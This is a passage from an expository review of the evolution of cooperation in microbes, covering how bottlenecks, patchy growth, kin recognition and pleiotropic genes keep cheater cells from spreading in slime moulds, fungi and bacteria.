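Wild *D. discoideum* does not start its fruiting bodies from one cell, but the cells in them are usually close relatives, partly because they grow in patches and recognize kin. To measure relatedness, Gilbert and colleagues collected deer droppings at a field station in Virginia, waited for fruiting bodies to appear, and identified strains by three variable stretches of DNA. Of the 88 whole fruiting bodies they analysed, 68 appeared to contain a single clone, which put relatedness at 0.86 or more. They then grew 1,039 individual spores from 75 other fruiting bodies, most of which also came from deer dung. They found one clone in 69 of those fruiting bodies and two or three in the other six. Average relatedness was 0.975, higher than in most colonies of social insects.

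The second method found fewer chimeras, perhaps because it sampled only about 14 spores per fruiting body. About half the time, a sample that small would miss a strain that supplied 5% of the spores. Missing such a small minority barely changes the estimate of relatedness.

Gilbert and colleagues worked out what sort of cheater could spread under these conditions. They assumed that a quarter of the cells in a normal fruiting body die in the stalk, so that a normal cell has a fitness of 0.75. A cheater that avoids the stalk has a fitness of 1 in a chimera. If a share c of fruiting bodies are clonal, and the cheater loses a fraction k of normal output when it is alone, it spreads only if

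(1 − c) + c × 0.75 × (1 − k) > 0.75

If 77% of fruiting bodies are clonal, as in the first sample, the cheater can lose at most 10% of its output when alone and still spread. If 92% are clonal, as in the second, the limit is 3%. Even allowing for sampling error, Gilbert and colleagues put the limit at 16.6%. This limit rules out any cheater that cannot fruit alone, but not a facultative cheater like *chtB*.

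They then tested the obligate cheater *chtA* in mixtures with normal cells. It increased its share at every proportion they tried, up to 75%, so it would keep spreading in a population where all groups had the same composition. But spore production fell as its share rose. Once *chtA* made up more than about a quarter of a mixture, it left fewer spores per cell than normal cells do in groups of their own. Since a rare cheater's r equals its share of the group, *chtA* could not invade a population with r above about 0.25. An earlier study had found a larger gain from cheating, but even that would not let *chtA* invade at the relatedness that Gilbert and colleagues found in the wild. These are predictions from single rounds of fruiting, not observations of evolving populations.

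As predicted, all 3,316 spores that Gilbert and colleagues grew from 95 wild fruiting bodies developed normally. Wild amoebae probably still encounter other strains often enough for competition between strains to matter. *Reduced social function in experimentally evolved Dictyostelium* (2023) found that lines competed less well in chimeras after evolving in laboratory conditions where this ability was irrelevant. This suggests that selection maintains the ability in nature.

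### A fungus that can undo its own bottleneck

In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) let matched populations of the fungus *Neurospora crassa* evolve at high and low relatedness, with new mutations as the only source of genetic variation. None of these slime-mould studies did this. The fungus grows as a network of filaments that branch and fuse, and nuclei can move through the network. The units that can cheat are therefore the nuclei, which compete to get into spores while the whole network supplies the resources for growth.

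The researchers kept eight lines of a normal strain, whose filaments fuse when they meet, and eight of a mutant strain that cannot fuse. They spread spores so densely that young colonies soon touched, and transferred the new spores to fresh plates 31 times. Both strains went through a single-celled spore at every transfer, but in the mutant strain each spore grew into a separate colony, so a cheating nucleus was confined to its own poorly growing colony. In the normal strain, neighbouring colonies merged, and the nuclei from different spores mixed again.

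Spore production fell in all eight lines that could fuse, by a factor of three on average, but did not change significantly in the lines that could not fuse. Every fusing line contained at least one type that produced significantly fewer spores than the ancestor when grown alone. Bastiaans and colleagues mixed these types with the ancestor at a ratio of one to nine, and all but three of them produced significantly more than their share of the spores. They did so mainly by reducing the ancestor's output and only slightly by raising their own.

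The two strains might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also tested three evolved types against a version of the ancestor that could not fuse with them. The evolved types lost their advantage, which confirms that fusion mattered. But they did not lose to the ancestor, even though one of them produced about 64 times fewer spores than the ancestor when grown alone. They were probably still taking something from their neighbours, such as enzymes that leak into the surroundings or the contents of cells that die when incompatible filaments meet. Keeping cheaters out of the body does not protect what it releases. A few of the lines that could not fuse also contained types with low spore yields.

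After ten more transfers, cheaters had taken over completely in only one of the eight fusing lines, where they had an advantage at every frequency. The other seven still contained both cheaters and cooperators. In one that the researchers examined closely, the cheater had an advantage only while it was rare.

### Species with and without bottlenecks

Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation Relatedness and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, looked across the tree of life and compared multicellular species that form clonal groups with those that do not. Drawing on this work, Howe and colleagues report that complex bodies that cannot live as separate cells, and that contain several kinds of sterile cell, have evolved only in groups that grow by cell division, never in groups that form when cells gather together. Strassmann and Queller suggest that conflict may explain why slime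 moulds, a group as old as the animals, have changed far less in form.

The comparison has few independent cases, since multicellularity has evolved only about 25 times. A bottleneck also has other benefits. Development can start afresh instead of building on a complicated adult body, every cell inherits any useful new mutation, and a single cell may travel more easily. The pattern fits the idea that bottlenecks allowed complex bodies to evolve by controlling cheaters, but these other benefits could also have produced it.

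Many animals also manage without a bottleneck for long periods. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, buds off new individuals every few days and only occasionally reproduces sexually. Sea stars, sea cucumbers and many worms can split in two. Strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* that reproduce only by splitting have been kept in laboratories for decades and seem to function as well as sexual strains. They carry more variation in their mitochondrial DNA, as we would expect if mutants pass from parent to offspring along with their neighbours. But biologists have hardly looked for cheating cells in such animals, so the apparent absence of cheating is weak evidence that they are safe from it.

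Howe and colleagues suggest that even rare bottlenecks may be enough to keep cheaters rare. The variance formula shows why this is plausible. When a thousand cells break off to found a new worm, 99.9% of the variation remains within it, and about 90% would remain after 100 such splits. A single egg then removes all of it. Rare bottlenecks would be enough if cheaters arise too rarely or spread too slowly to do serious damage between eggs.

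### What a bottleneck cannot do

A bottleneck acts only when a new group begins. It doesn't stop a mutant that arises later from multiplying within the group, which is why bodies that began as one cell can develop tumours. The cells of most tumours die with the body, so they don't reach the next generation, but the tumour can still harm the animal.

A bottleneck also does not stop a harmful mutation from passing to offspring. In men, the stem cells that make sperm divide throughout adult life. Some mutations make these cells multiply faster, so mutant cells supply a growing share of the sperm. Howe and colleagues describe developmental disorders that arise this way and whose frequency rises with the father's age faster than the mutation rate alone would predict. When a mutant sperm fertilizes an egg, every cell of the child inherits the mutation. The mutant cells then have no normal cells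 to outcompete, but the mutation still alters growth signals that the fetus needs to develop. Selection can remove the mutation if affected children leave fewer descendants, though new copies keep arising in other fathers.

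## How patchy growth, limited movement and recognition keep cheaters from their victims

Starting a group from a single founder separates cheaters from cooperators completely, but only when the group begins. Limited movement, which biologists call population viscosity, separates them less sharply but can do so continuously. When a cell divides and its daughters stay nearby, most of its neighbours are close relatives, and a new cheater's descendants grow largely beside one another. Hamilton suggested that limited movement could favour altruism even if organisms could not recognize kin.

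### Patches that form by chance

A colony that spreads over a surface breaks up into single-clone patches even if its founders were thoroughly mixed. Only a thin layer of cells at the edge is dividing. Any short stretch of the edge contains few of them, so chance largely decides which ones leave descendants in the next layer. This random change in how common each variant is, called genetic drift, is strongest where numbers are small. A variant that disappears from a stretch of the edge rarely returns, because the cells behind the edge have mostly stopped dividing. As the colony expands, fewer lineages share the edge and each one holds a longer piece of it. The edge itself also lengthens, so a lineage that keeps a tenth of the edge of a circular colony holds about 6 mm when the colony's radius is 1 cm, and 44 mm when it is 7 cm.

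Bacterial colonies were known to form such patches, but *D. discoideum* amoebae crawl and might mix faster than drift can separate them. In *Structured growth and genetic drift raise relatedness in the social amoeba*, Buttery, Jack and colleagues (2012) tested this by mixing cells of one wild strain with cells of the same strain that carried a red fluorescent label. They put ten million cells in the centre of a plate of bacteria and let them eat their way outwards. The two kinds of cell differed only in the label, so kin recognition could not separate them. Distinct patches formed whether the labelled cells made up 50%, 5% or 1% of the mixture.

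The researchers then counted the spores in fruiting bodies at four distances from the centre of plates that had started with equal numbers. Relatedness within fruiting bodies, measured against the whole plate, rose from zero at the centre to 0.36 at the edge. It reached 0.68 when the nutrients were diluted fifty-fold, probably because scarce food leaves fewer cells dividing at the edge, which strengthens drift. Gilbert and colleagues estimated that the obligate cheater *chtA* can no longer invade once relatedness reaches about 0.25, and both figures are above that. Fruiting bodies on the borders between patches still contained both kinds of cell.

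A chance mutation on another plate showed that a patch can start from a single mutant. The plate held one clone of a different wild strain, and the mutation arose as the colony grew. The mutant's descendants formed a wedge of cells that could not build normal fruiting bodies, with normal cells on either side. The wedge was wide, which suggests that the mutant grew faster than its parent. Buttery and colleagues did not test whether the mutant cheated, but if it did, most of its potential victims were too far away for it to exploit.

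Amoebae in soil and dung seldom spread from one dense, mixed drop. In *Fine-scale spatial ecology drives kin selection relatedness among cooperating amoebae*, smith, Strassmann and Queller (2016) spread between 100 and a million spores evenly over each plate, giving average spacings from roughly 7 mm to less than 0.1 mm. They found that a few millimetres between founders is enough to make most fruiting bodies largely clonal, even though the amoebae move as they feed. Soil populations are sparse and patchy at about that scale. This helps explain why wild fruiting bodies are so uniform, even though an earlier survey found more than one strain in 63% of the 6 mm wide soil cores that contained the species.

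### Synthetic life cycles

In *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity in synthetic lifecycles?* (2017), Inglis, Ryu and colleagues tested whether growth and dispersal alone can keep cheaters out. They treated each plate of amoebae as an organism and each transfer to a fresh plate as its reproduction. They first evolved a cheater by mixing spores for 15 transfers. This produced nine clones that could not fruit, but only two of them took more than their share of spores when mixed with the ancestor. They used the stronger of these two to start 24 plates with 1% cheaters and 99% ancestors.

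The researchers let the amoebae grow outwards from the centre on half of the plates and spread them evenly on the other half. At each transfer they took 16 fruiting bodies, either from one spot or from 16 spots around a circle. They recorded the results after five rounds of growth.

| | Spores from one spot | Spores from 16 spots |
|---|---|---|
| Growth outwards from the centre | Cheaters failed to spread | Cheaters increased on all six plates, by the most of any treatment |
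| Growth from cells spread evenly | Cheaters failed to spread | Cheaters increased on four of six plates |

Taking spores from one spot kept cheaters out regardless of how the amoebae had grown. It works like a loose bottleneck, since neighbouring fruiting bodies tend to come from the same few founders. But Inglis and colleagues could not tell whether it selected against cheaters or missed them by chance. With cheaters at 1% and six plates per treatment, a sample from one spot would usually contain none. Sampling could also select against cheaters, because a patch of them has so few fruiting bodies that an experimenter who needs 16 may have to take some from neighbouring cooperators.

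The largest increase was surprising because growth from the centre should have raised relatedness and protected the cooperators. But the cheater also divided faster than its ancestor. Cells at an expanding edge go through more generations than cells that start evenly spread, so this advantage had longer to build up. The faster cells also occupied new ground before the slower ones reached it. In a separate test that began with 10% cheaters, their share was much higher at the edge of the plate than at the centre.

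Patchy growth therefore protects cooperators from a mutant that gains by exploiting its neighbours, but it can help one that gains by outgrowing them. Inglis and colleagues suggest that firmer barriers would contain even fast-growing mutants, as in a plant or a fungus, where cells in one branch cannot move into another.

### When relatives are also competitors

Limited movement keeps relatives close enough to help one another, but it also makes them compete for the same food and space. If an altruist helps its sister raise more offspring in a crowded patch, those offspring may displace the altruist's other relatives.

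Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, show how to include this in Hamilton's rule. Suppose an actor gives up c offspring so that a partner gains b, and the number of places in the population is fixed. The extra b − c offspring must then displace others. Let Q be the probability that the partner carries the actor's gene by descent, and Qc the same probability for the competitors that lose places. Counting every gain and loss by its chance of involving the gene, altruism spreads when

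Qb − c − Qc(b − c) > 0

which rearranges to

R × b > c, where R = (Q − Qc) / (1 − Qc)

R is relatedness measured against competitors. If partners share the gene with probability Q = 0.9 and the competitors are strangers (Qc = 0), R is 0.9, as in the simple rule. If the competitors are fairly close relatives (Qc = 0.8), R falls to 0.5 and the benefit must be more than twice the cost. If the competitors are as closely related as the partner (Qc = 0.9), R is 0 and no benefit can outweigh any cost. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) had already made the general point that Hamilton's rule still holds when relatedness is measured against the local competitive neighbourhood.

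The formula also applies to cheating. Where R is 0, selection does not oppose taking from a close relative, because whatever the victim loses makes room for others that are just as closely related to the cheater.

In the simplest model of a viscous population, the gain in relatedness and the extra competition cancel. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, analysed a simulation in which the two appeared to balance exactly. Kanwal and Gardner (2022), in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, set out the result for infinitely many patches, each with n asexual breeders. The breeders' offspring help one another survive, a fixed fraction of the survivors leaves for other patches, and n survivors chosen at random in each patch become the next breeders. Altruism then spreads only if the benefit exceeds n times the cost, whatever fraction leaves.

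With ten breeders per patch and no deaths on the journey, their equations give these values.

| Share of offspring that leaves | Q, identity with patch-mates | Qc, identity with competitors | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

When all the offspring leave, two patch-mates share the gene by descent only if they have the same mother, and the chance of that is one in ten. When only 1% leave, patch-mates are more closely related than full siblings, but altruism is no easier to evolve, because an extra survivor is likely to stay at home and compete for a place with others who were nearly all born there too.

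The cancellation is a result from a particular model, and Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, argue that it is not exact even there. But it shows that high relatedness among neighbours is not enough by itself, and Buttery and colleagues acknowledge that it applies to their patches of amoebae.

### Separating relatedness from competition

In nature, less movement usually raises both relatedness and local competition, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Experimenters varied the two separately in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The normal strain releases an iron-binding siderophore that colours its colonies green. A mutant that makes none forms white colonies, and when iron is scarce it grows better near normal cells.

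Each population consisted of 12 tubes and began with equal numbers of the two strains overall. The experimenters founded each tube from one clone for high relatedness and from two clones for lower relatedness. To make competition population-wide, they pooled the cells from all 12 tubes and drew the next founders at random, so a productive tube supplied more of them. To make it local, they took the same number of founders from every tube, however well it had grown. They kept four populations under each of the four conditions for six transfers, or about 42 generations.

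Cooperators increased only where each tube had one founder and competition was wide. With one founder and local competition, their share did not change, but the design made any other result unlikely because every tube was pure and supplied the same number of founders. With two founders per tube, cheaters increased. High relatedness helped cooperators less when competition was local, as the formula predicts. Relatedness, the scale of competition and the interaction between them accounted for 94% of the variation in the cooperators' final share.

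### What restores the benefit of staying close

Cooperation among neighbours can evolve if those who receive help are closer relatives than those who lose out because of it. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes this as a difference in how local cooperation and competition are. A life cycle that alternates between staying and leaving can create this difference. Slime-mould amoebae, for example, feed and fruit among clone-mates, and then their spores disperse. Saxer and colleagues point out that competition among relatives is less likely to cancel the benefits of cooperation when dispersal comes before a stage of high relatedness.

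A small group of relatives can also bud off and settle elsewhere together. The group keeps its high Q but now competes with strangers. Inglis and colleagues note that such budding occurs in organisms from microbes to cooperatively breeding birds.

Helping a relative that is about to leave can be worth even more. Krupp and Maciejewski consider an actor that stays among close relatives and helps one that will disperse. The actor's sacrifice frees room for its own relatives, while the partner's extra offspring displace strangers. If the actor shares the gene with its partner and its own neighbours with probability 0.8, but never with the partner's future neighbours, R is 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or 4. Selection then favours giving up almost four offspring to give the partner one more. This extreme result requires the actor to be able to tell which relatives will leave, for example because they have wings.

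Altruism can also be favoured when a successful patch can grow. In another paper, Taylor (1992) quotes Hamilton's remark from 1971 that a model without long-range migration or "elastic expansion from vigorous areas" is "rather hostile to altruism". With Q and Qc both at 0.9, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, an altruistic act produces two extra offspring. If the number of places is fixed, they displace two neighbours, and the sum is −1 + 2.7 − 1.8 = −0.1. If the patch can make room for one of them, only one neighbour is displaced and the sum rises to +0.8.

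Kanwal and Gardner found that limited dispersal favours altruism even with fixed patch sizes, if individuals can adjust to crowding. In their model, selection favours leaving crowded patches until every patch keeps the same number of offspring. The extra survivors that altruism produces all move out, so they no longer compete with relatives at home. With ten breeders per patch and half of the migrants dying on the way, the equations give an average dispersal rate of about 10%. Altruism then needs a benefit of only about 2.7 times its cost, compared with ten times in Taylor's case. In simulations of 50,000 breeders, altruism also evolved more easily where dispersal was rarer. The model assumes that individuals can judge how crowded their patch is, which will not be true of every microbe.

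### Recognition by matching proteins

Some microbes also sort themselves actively. *D. discoideum* cells have two surface proteins, TgrB1 and TgrC1, that vary greatly between strains. During aggregation, TgrC1 on one cell acts as a signal and TgrB1 on another acts as its receptor. Cells with compatible versions stick together, and a single compatible pair is enough. Jahan and colleagues report that strains separate more when their proteins bind weakly to each other. If the proteins are different enough, the strains form separate slugs, although these can fuse later.

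This sorting can exclude cheaters. In one experiment, an obligate cheater with incompatible Tgr proteins did not get into the final fruiting body. The experimenters suggested that separating strains early in development may be enough to stop such a cheater, even if the slugs later fuse. But sorting is weaker in *D. discoideum* than in its relatives *D. violaceum*, *D. purpureum* and *D. giganteum*, which separate into mostly clonal aggregates. According to Smith and colleagues, recognition in *D. discoideum* is too weak to explain why its wild fruiting bodies are so uniform, so they looked to the spacing of founders for an explanation.

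The receptor also affects which cells die. Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, mixed normal cells with mutants whose TgrB1 was permanently active. The mutants ended up in the stalk, and the normal cells made more spores. When the mutants instead lacked TgrB1, they made more spores and the normal cells made more stalk. This is direct evidence for a greenbeard, a genetic element that makes its carriers display a signal, recognize it in others and behave altruistically towards those that show it. *A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba* lists candidate greenbeards in yeast, fire ants and vertebrates, but notes that few helping greenbeards have been shown to explain who cooperates with whom in nature.

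The experiment also reveals a weakness in this recognition system, because cells without TgrB1 presumably still display TgrC1. Normal cells can therefore respond to that signal without getting the same altruism in return. According to Jahan and colleagues, these mutants cannot develop past the aggregate stage on their own, so high relatedness should keep them rare.

### Recognition by poison

Many bacteria attack strangers rather than just avoiding them. One reason selection can favour this is that the attacker's relatives take the victim's place. If the victim is unrelated (Q = 0) and most competitors are close relatives (Qc = 0.8), the formula for R gives −4, so selection favours the attack even when the attacker loses almost four times as much fitness as the victim.

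When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, more than 100,000 cells gather into a fruiting body. Only 1 to 10% become spores and most of the others burst, so a cheater has much to gain. Cells inject toxins into their neighbours, and clone-mates survive because they carry the matching antidotes. In *Aggregative chimeric multicellularity in the absence of lethal kin discrimination*, Weltzer, Roy and colleagues (2026) mixed a strain from a German forest with a laboratory strain originally from Iowa. Few fruiting bodies formed, and nearly all contained only one strain, usually the German one. Both strains made fewer spores than they did alone.

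When the researchers then disabled the injection system in both strains, the strains stopped killing each other, built fruiting bodies together and made about as many spores as they did separately. The German strain made somewhat more than it did alone, and the Iowan strain did not make noticeably fewer. The two still sorted in a milder way, drifting over several days into separate regions inside the shared fruiting bodies.

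Unrelated strains can therefore build a working fruiting body together, and in this pair the killing harmed spore production more than the mixing did. The killing might still help against cheaters, because neither strain was known to be a cheater and the experiment covered only one round of fruiting. Over many rounds of mixing, a cheater that arose in one strain could spread through the other. Jahan and colleagues also warn against assuming that incompatibility evolved to exclude foreign strains. Laboratory populations of *M. xanthus* have become incompatible with their own ancestors without encountering any foreign strains.

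Contact with non-kin can also limit cheaters indirectly. *Bacillus subtilis* swarms over surfaces using surfactin, a slippery substance that cells release and share. In *Nonkin interactions between Bacillus subtilis soil isolates*, Belcijan Pandur, Kraigher and colleagues (2024) mixed a normal strain with an equal number of mutants that make no surfactin. By the second cycle of swarming, the mutants usually made up more than 80% of the cells at the edge, and by the third, the swarm could not move.

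The researchers then let the mixed swarm run into another swarm for one cycle. Depending on the strain, meeting an unrelated swarm cut the mutant's gain relative to its parent to about a third or a half of what it was when meeting a swarm of its own clone. Meeting a closely related strain did not reduce the gain. The unrelated bacteria's antagonism at the boundary somehow harmed the mutants more than the normal cells, without the bacteria needing to identify the cheaters.

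Evidence that this works over longer periods is weaker. Belcijan Pandur and colleagues let initially normal populations evolve for 20 cycles, or about 350 generations, while each repeatedly met one kind of neighbour. Clones that swarmed badly or not at all appeared in 2 of 13 populations that met an unrelated strain, 8 of 14 that met a close relative, and 3 of 12 that met their own clone. The results for the unrelated strain and the same clone were not significantly different. If antagonism alone explained the pattern, defects should have been about as common in populations that met their own clone as in those that met a close relative. Some of the defective clones also spread better or worse than their success against the parent strain would predict.

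### Why recognition misses a new mutant

All of these systems compare particular markers, such as Tgr proteins or toxins and their antidotes, but a cheating mutation almost always occurs in some other gene. Damage to any of more than 100 *D. discoideum* genes may cause cheating, and a cell with such damage normally keeps the same TgrB1 and TgrC1 as its clone-mates, so it still binds to them. The surfactin mutant likewise swarms freely with its parent strain.

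More sensitive markers would not solve the problem. Weltzer and colleagues note that even nearly identical *M. xanthus* isolates can be incompatible, but in the pairs that biologists have examined, the differences lay in toxin genes on stretches of viral DNA. A cell cannot tell from such differences whether its neighbour cheats. If cells rejected every neighbour with a new mutation, they would reject far more harmless mutants than cheaters, and a large clone could not hold together.

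Jahan and colleagues describe a study that sequenced 120 clones from six wild fruiting bodies of *M. xanthus*. Each fruiting body contained some genetic variants, but these differed by only a few mutations and descended from a recent common ancestor. The variants had therefore arisen by mutation within the group, and unrelated strains had been kept out.

Recognition can still stop a cheater from moving into other clones, which confines the damage to the lineage where it began. Within that lineage, recognition cannot separate cheaters from their victims, but patchy growth can, because it groups cells by descent whichever gene has changed. The wedge of non-fruiting amoebae on Buttery and colleagues' plate formed among cells that could not distinguish the mutants from other cells.

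## Genes with several effects that make cheating costly

A recognition system cannot keep out a new cheater that carries the same markers as its clone-mates. Selection can still remove the cheater if the mutation that stops it from cooperating also damages something it needs. This can happen through pleiotropy, where one gene affects two or more traits. Suppose one gene switches on both the release of a shared enzyme and the digestion of a food that benefits only the cell that digests it. A mutant that loses the gene saves the resources needed to make the enzyme but can no longer digest the food.

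dos Santos and colleagues add this private loss, d, to their version of Hamilton's rule. Cooperation then spreads when

r × (N − 1)b/N > c − b/N − d

For a new mutant, r at the mutated gene is close to zero, so the left side is also close to zero and the outcome depends mostly on the right side. In the earlier example of a ten-cell group, each producer gives up 1 to make a benefit of 5 that all ten cells share equally. A cell that stops producing saves 1 but loses its own 0.5 share of the benefit, for a net gain of 0.5. If cheating also causes a private loss greater than 0.5, it leaves the cell worse off, even among unrelated cells.

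In the table, each cell leaves 10 offspring before costs and benefits, and the mutant is in a group with nine cooperators. In groups without a mutant, every cooperator leaves 14 offspring.

| Private loss, d | Mutant's offspring | Each neighbour's offspring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5 | 13.5 | The mutant beats its neighbours and cooperators elsewhere |
| 0.7 | 13.8 | 13.5 | It beats its neighbours but not cooperators elsewhere |
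| 1.2 | 13.3 | 13.5 | It loses to both |

With a private loss of 0.7, the mutant becomes rarer in a population whose groups break up and re-form at random every generation, but it still spreads inside any group that stays together. It stops spreading there only if its private loss exceeds the full loss from cooperating, which is 1.

### An amoeba mutant that fails to become spores

Foster, Shaulsky and colleagues reported the best-known case, the *D. discoideum* gene *dimA*, in 2004. Scott (2022), in *Cooperation loci are more pleiotropic than private loci*, explains why cells that lose the gene would be expected to cheat. Some cells in a developing group receive a chemical signal to become stalk, and these cells die. Cells without a working *dimA* gene do not respond to the signal, so they should avoid the stalk and supply more than their share of the spores. In mixtures with normal cells,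 however, very few of the mutants become spores.

This protects the group only against mutations in *dimA*. Other mutants, such as *chtC*, gain spores in mixtures without any such penalty.

### A shared enzyme and a private one

The other well-studied case is the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which uses quorum sensing to time the release of many shared products. Each cell releases a signal molecule, which builds up as the cells become crowded. At high enough concentrations, the signal binds to the protein LasR, which switches on many genes. One of them encodes elastase, a protease (an enzyme that breaks down protein) that works outside the cell.

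*Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Microbial Community Interactions* (Abisado, Benomar and colleagues, 2018) reviews work on bacteria whose only food is casein, a milk protein. The bacteria need elastase to digest casein, but any cell nearby can absorb the fragments. Mutants without a working LasR appear within 100 generations and soon make up 25 to 50% of the population. They are obligate cheaters in this setting because they cannot grow on casein by themselves.

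LasR also controls an enzyme that breaks down adenosine, a building block of RNA that the bacteria can use as food. The enzyme stays within the cell's outer membrane, so the cell that makes it gets the benefit. In 2012 Dandekar, Chugani and Greenberg added adenosine to the casein, and LasR mutants no longer spread. The mutants could still absorb protein fragments their neighbours released, but only the cooperators could also use the adenosine.

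Abisado and colleagues describe a similar link in the bacterium *Chromobacterium violaceum*. Its quorum sensing controls both a shared protease and a pump that removes certain antibiotics from the cell. Quorum-sensing mutants do not emerge when those antibiotics are present. In both species the defence depends on the surroundings, because without adenosine or antibiotics the mutant loses nothing by giving up the private trait, and d is zero.

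Some cheaters avoid the private loss by not making the signal that LasR detects. Cells need a gene called *lasI* to make this signal. A *lasI* mutant saves the resources needed to make it, but its LasR still works and responds to its neighbours' signal. *The Fitness of Pseudomonas aeruginosa Quorum Sensing Signal Cheats* reports that such mutants outcompeted normal cells even when growth depended on a private enzyme, though they did less well when the signal could not spread as easily. The link to adenosine therefore protects against the loss of LasR but not against the loss of the signal.

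LasR's control of the private enzyme discourages cheating, but it may have evolved for other reasons. Schuster, Sexton and Hense (2017), in *Why Quorum Sensing Controls Private Goods*, argue that the stabilizing effect is a by-product of other benefits. *Sharing the sandbox* suggests one possible benefit. If adenosine is mostly available where bacteria are crowded, quorum sensing would prepare cells to use it at the right time.

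### The dispute over cyanide

*P. aeruginosa* also makes hydrogen cyanide under the control of quorum sensing. In 2015 Wang, Schaefer and colleagues proposed that cooperators use it to restrain LasR mutants. On their account, a cell that loses LasR stops making protease and also loses its resistance to cyanide, so cyanide from neighbouring cooperators harms the mutant more than it harms them. This would be a form of policing, because the mutant's private loss would come from an attack by other cells.

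Smith, Cozart and colleagues (2019), in *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide*, tested the idea and rejected it. They grew LasR mutants, starting at 1% of the population, on casein for a day with either normal cells or cooperators that could not make cyanide. The mutants gained equally in both mixtures. The researchers detected no cyanide in well-aerated cultures, which matched the conditions of the original work. Cyanide added to separate cultures on a richer food slowed normal cells and LasR mutants equally, but severely stunted a strain without two sets of resistance genes. Cyanide switched on one of these sets even in LasR mutants, and the other was active in them anyway.

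A few months later, Yan, Asfahl and colleagues (2019) reported the opposite in *Conditional quorum-sensing induction of a cyanide-insensitive terminal oxidase stabilizes cooperating populations*. In their tests, the dose of cyanide that killed half of the cells was about 470 micromolar for normal bacteria but only 60 for LasR mutants. They traced the difference to *cioAB*, a pair of genes for an enzyme that lets cells keep using oxygen in the presence of cyanide. When exposed to cyanide, cells with intact quorum sensing made eight times as much *cioAB* RNA as cells without it. They then grew LasR mutants with cooperators for several days. The mutants levelled off at about 20% of the population among normal cooperators, but reached about half within three days among cooperators without *cioA*, and those cultures failed after the fifth day.

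Smith and colleagues argue that cheaters level off in long experiments because cooperators start out far more numerous and so are more likely to acquire unrelated helpful mutations. But cooperators without *cioA* were just as numerous at the start and still failed, which is better evidence for cyanide's role than the levelling off is. On the other hand, Smith and colleagues directly compared cooperators with and without cyanide and found no difference, even over three days. The two groups also disagree about whether LasR mutants are more sensitive to cyanide. The refutation is convincing for the conditions that Smith and colleagues tested, but it doesn't rule out an effect in others.

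Castañeda-Tamez, Ramírez-Peris and colleagues (2018), in *Pyocyanin Restricts Social Cheating in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, attribute an effect similar to cyanide's to pyocyanin, another toxin that quorum sensing controls. In *Burkholderia thailandensis*, according to Abisado and colleagues, quorum sensing controls both a toxin that cells inject on contact and the protein that protects against it. A mutant that loses quorum sensing also loses this protection, and its neighbours kill it.

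### Whether mutation can break the link

dos Santos and colleagues object that all of this treats the link as permanent. A cell could first acquire a mutation that puts the two traits under separate control, and one of its descendants could then lose only the cooperative trait. That descendant would be an ordinary cheater with no private loss.

One simulation followed 100 patches of cells. Each patch started with ten cells, grew for ten generations, and then sent its cells into a common pool that supplied the founders of the next patches. A cell could not reproduce without a private trait that was linked to cooperation. When nothing could break this link, cooperation persisted at any relatedness. When mutation could break it, cooperation persisted only where Hamilton's rule already favoured it.

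The argument that a permanent link preserves cooperation is also too broad, because such a link could preserve a trait that harms everyone, such as the release of an antibiotic to which the cell itself has no resistance. Selection would keep the trait as long as losing it harmed the cell more than the antibiotic did.

Bacteria do rewire these controls, and a single mutation can either break or create a link between shared and private traits. dos Santos and colleagues cite an experiment in which *P. aeruginosa* evolved cheats that stopped making a shared product but kept a private one. *Selection for increased quorum-sensing cooperation in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Oshri, Zrihen and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which a link formed. Four tubes of bacteria without LasR showed no visible growth on casein for a month, but all four had turned cloudy within 37 days. Most of the sequenced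 isolates had mutations in a gene called *mexT*. Losing *mexT* gave the cell a private benefit and activated a second quorum-sensing system, which restored some of the protease.

In *An anticipatory mechanism enhances the cooperative behaviors of quorum sensing mutants*, Yuan, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied a strain whose altered LasR barely worked. Its cooperative behaviour returned when it also lost the gene *psdR*. How much a LasR mutation harms a strain thus depends partly on the rest of the genome, which can also change.

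dos Santos and colleagues accept that the two effects of *dimA* may be inseparable because one gene appears to cause both. Frénoy, Taddei and Misevic (2013), in *Genetic Architecture Promotes the Evolution and Maintenance of Cooperation*, examined an even tighter connection in digital organisms, simulated creatures with genomes of zeros and ones. Some of their genes for a shared secretion overlapped with genes for metabolism, so one mutation could damage both. Populations with more of these overlaps kept more of their cooperation when cheaters invaded. When cooperation evolved from scratch, overlaps were unusually common if secretion greatly reduced the secretor's fitness, but not if it reduced it only slightly. dos Santos and colleagues suggest that overlapping genes may be especially hard to separate, or that the simulations were too short or the populations too small for selection to do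 so.

A private benefit can also come from the cooperative act itself, so there is no separate genetic link for a mutation to break. Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, grew yeast that release sugars into their surroundings alongside yeast that only consume them. After about 200 generations, the cooperators had become more common in every line. Each line had duplicated stretches of DNA that probably helped the cooperators capture more of the sugar they released. A cell that stopped releasing sugar would lose this advantage.

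### Cause or consequence of cooperation

If links do not preserve cooperation, something else must explain why they exist. Dos Santos and colleagues think the most likely explanation in bacteria is efficiency, because cells often need the shared and private products under the same conditions. But cooperation could also favour links. In their simulations, when relatedness and the benefit of cooperation were both high, cooperators with linked traits became more common than cooperators without them.

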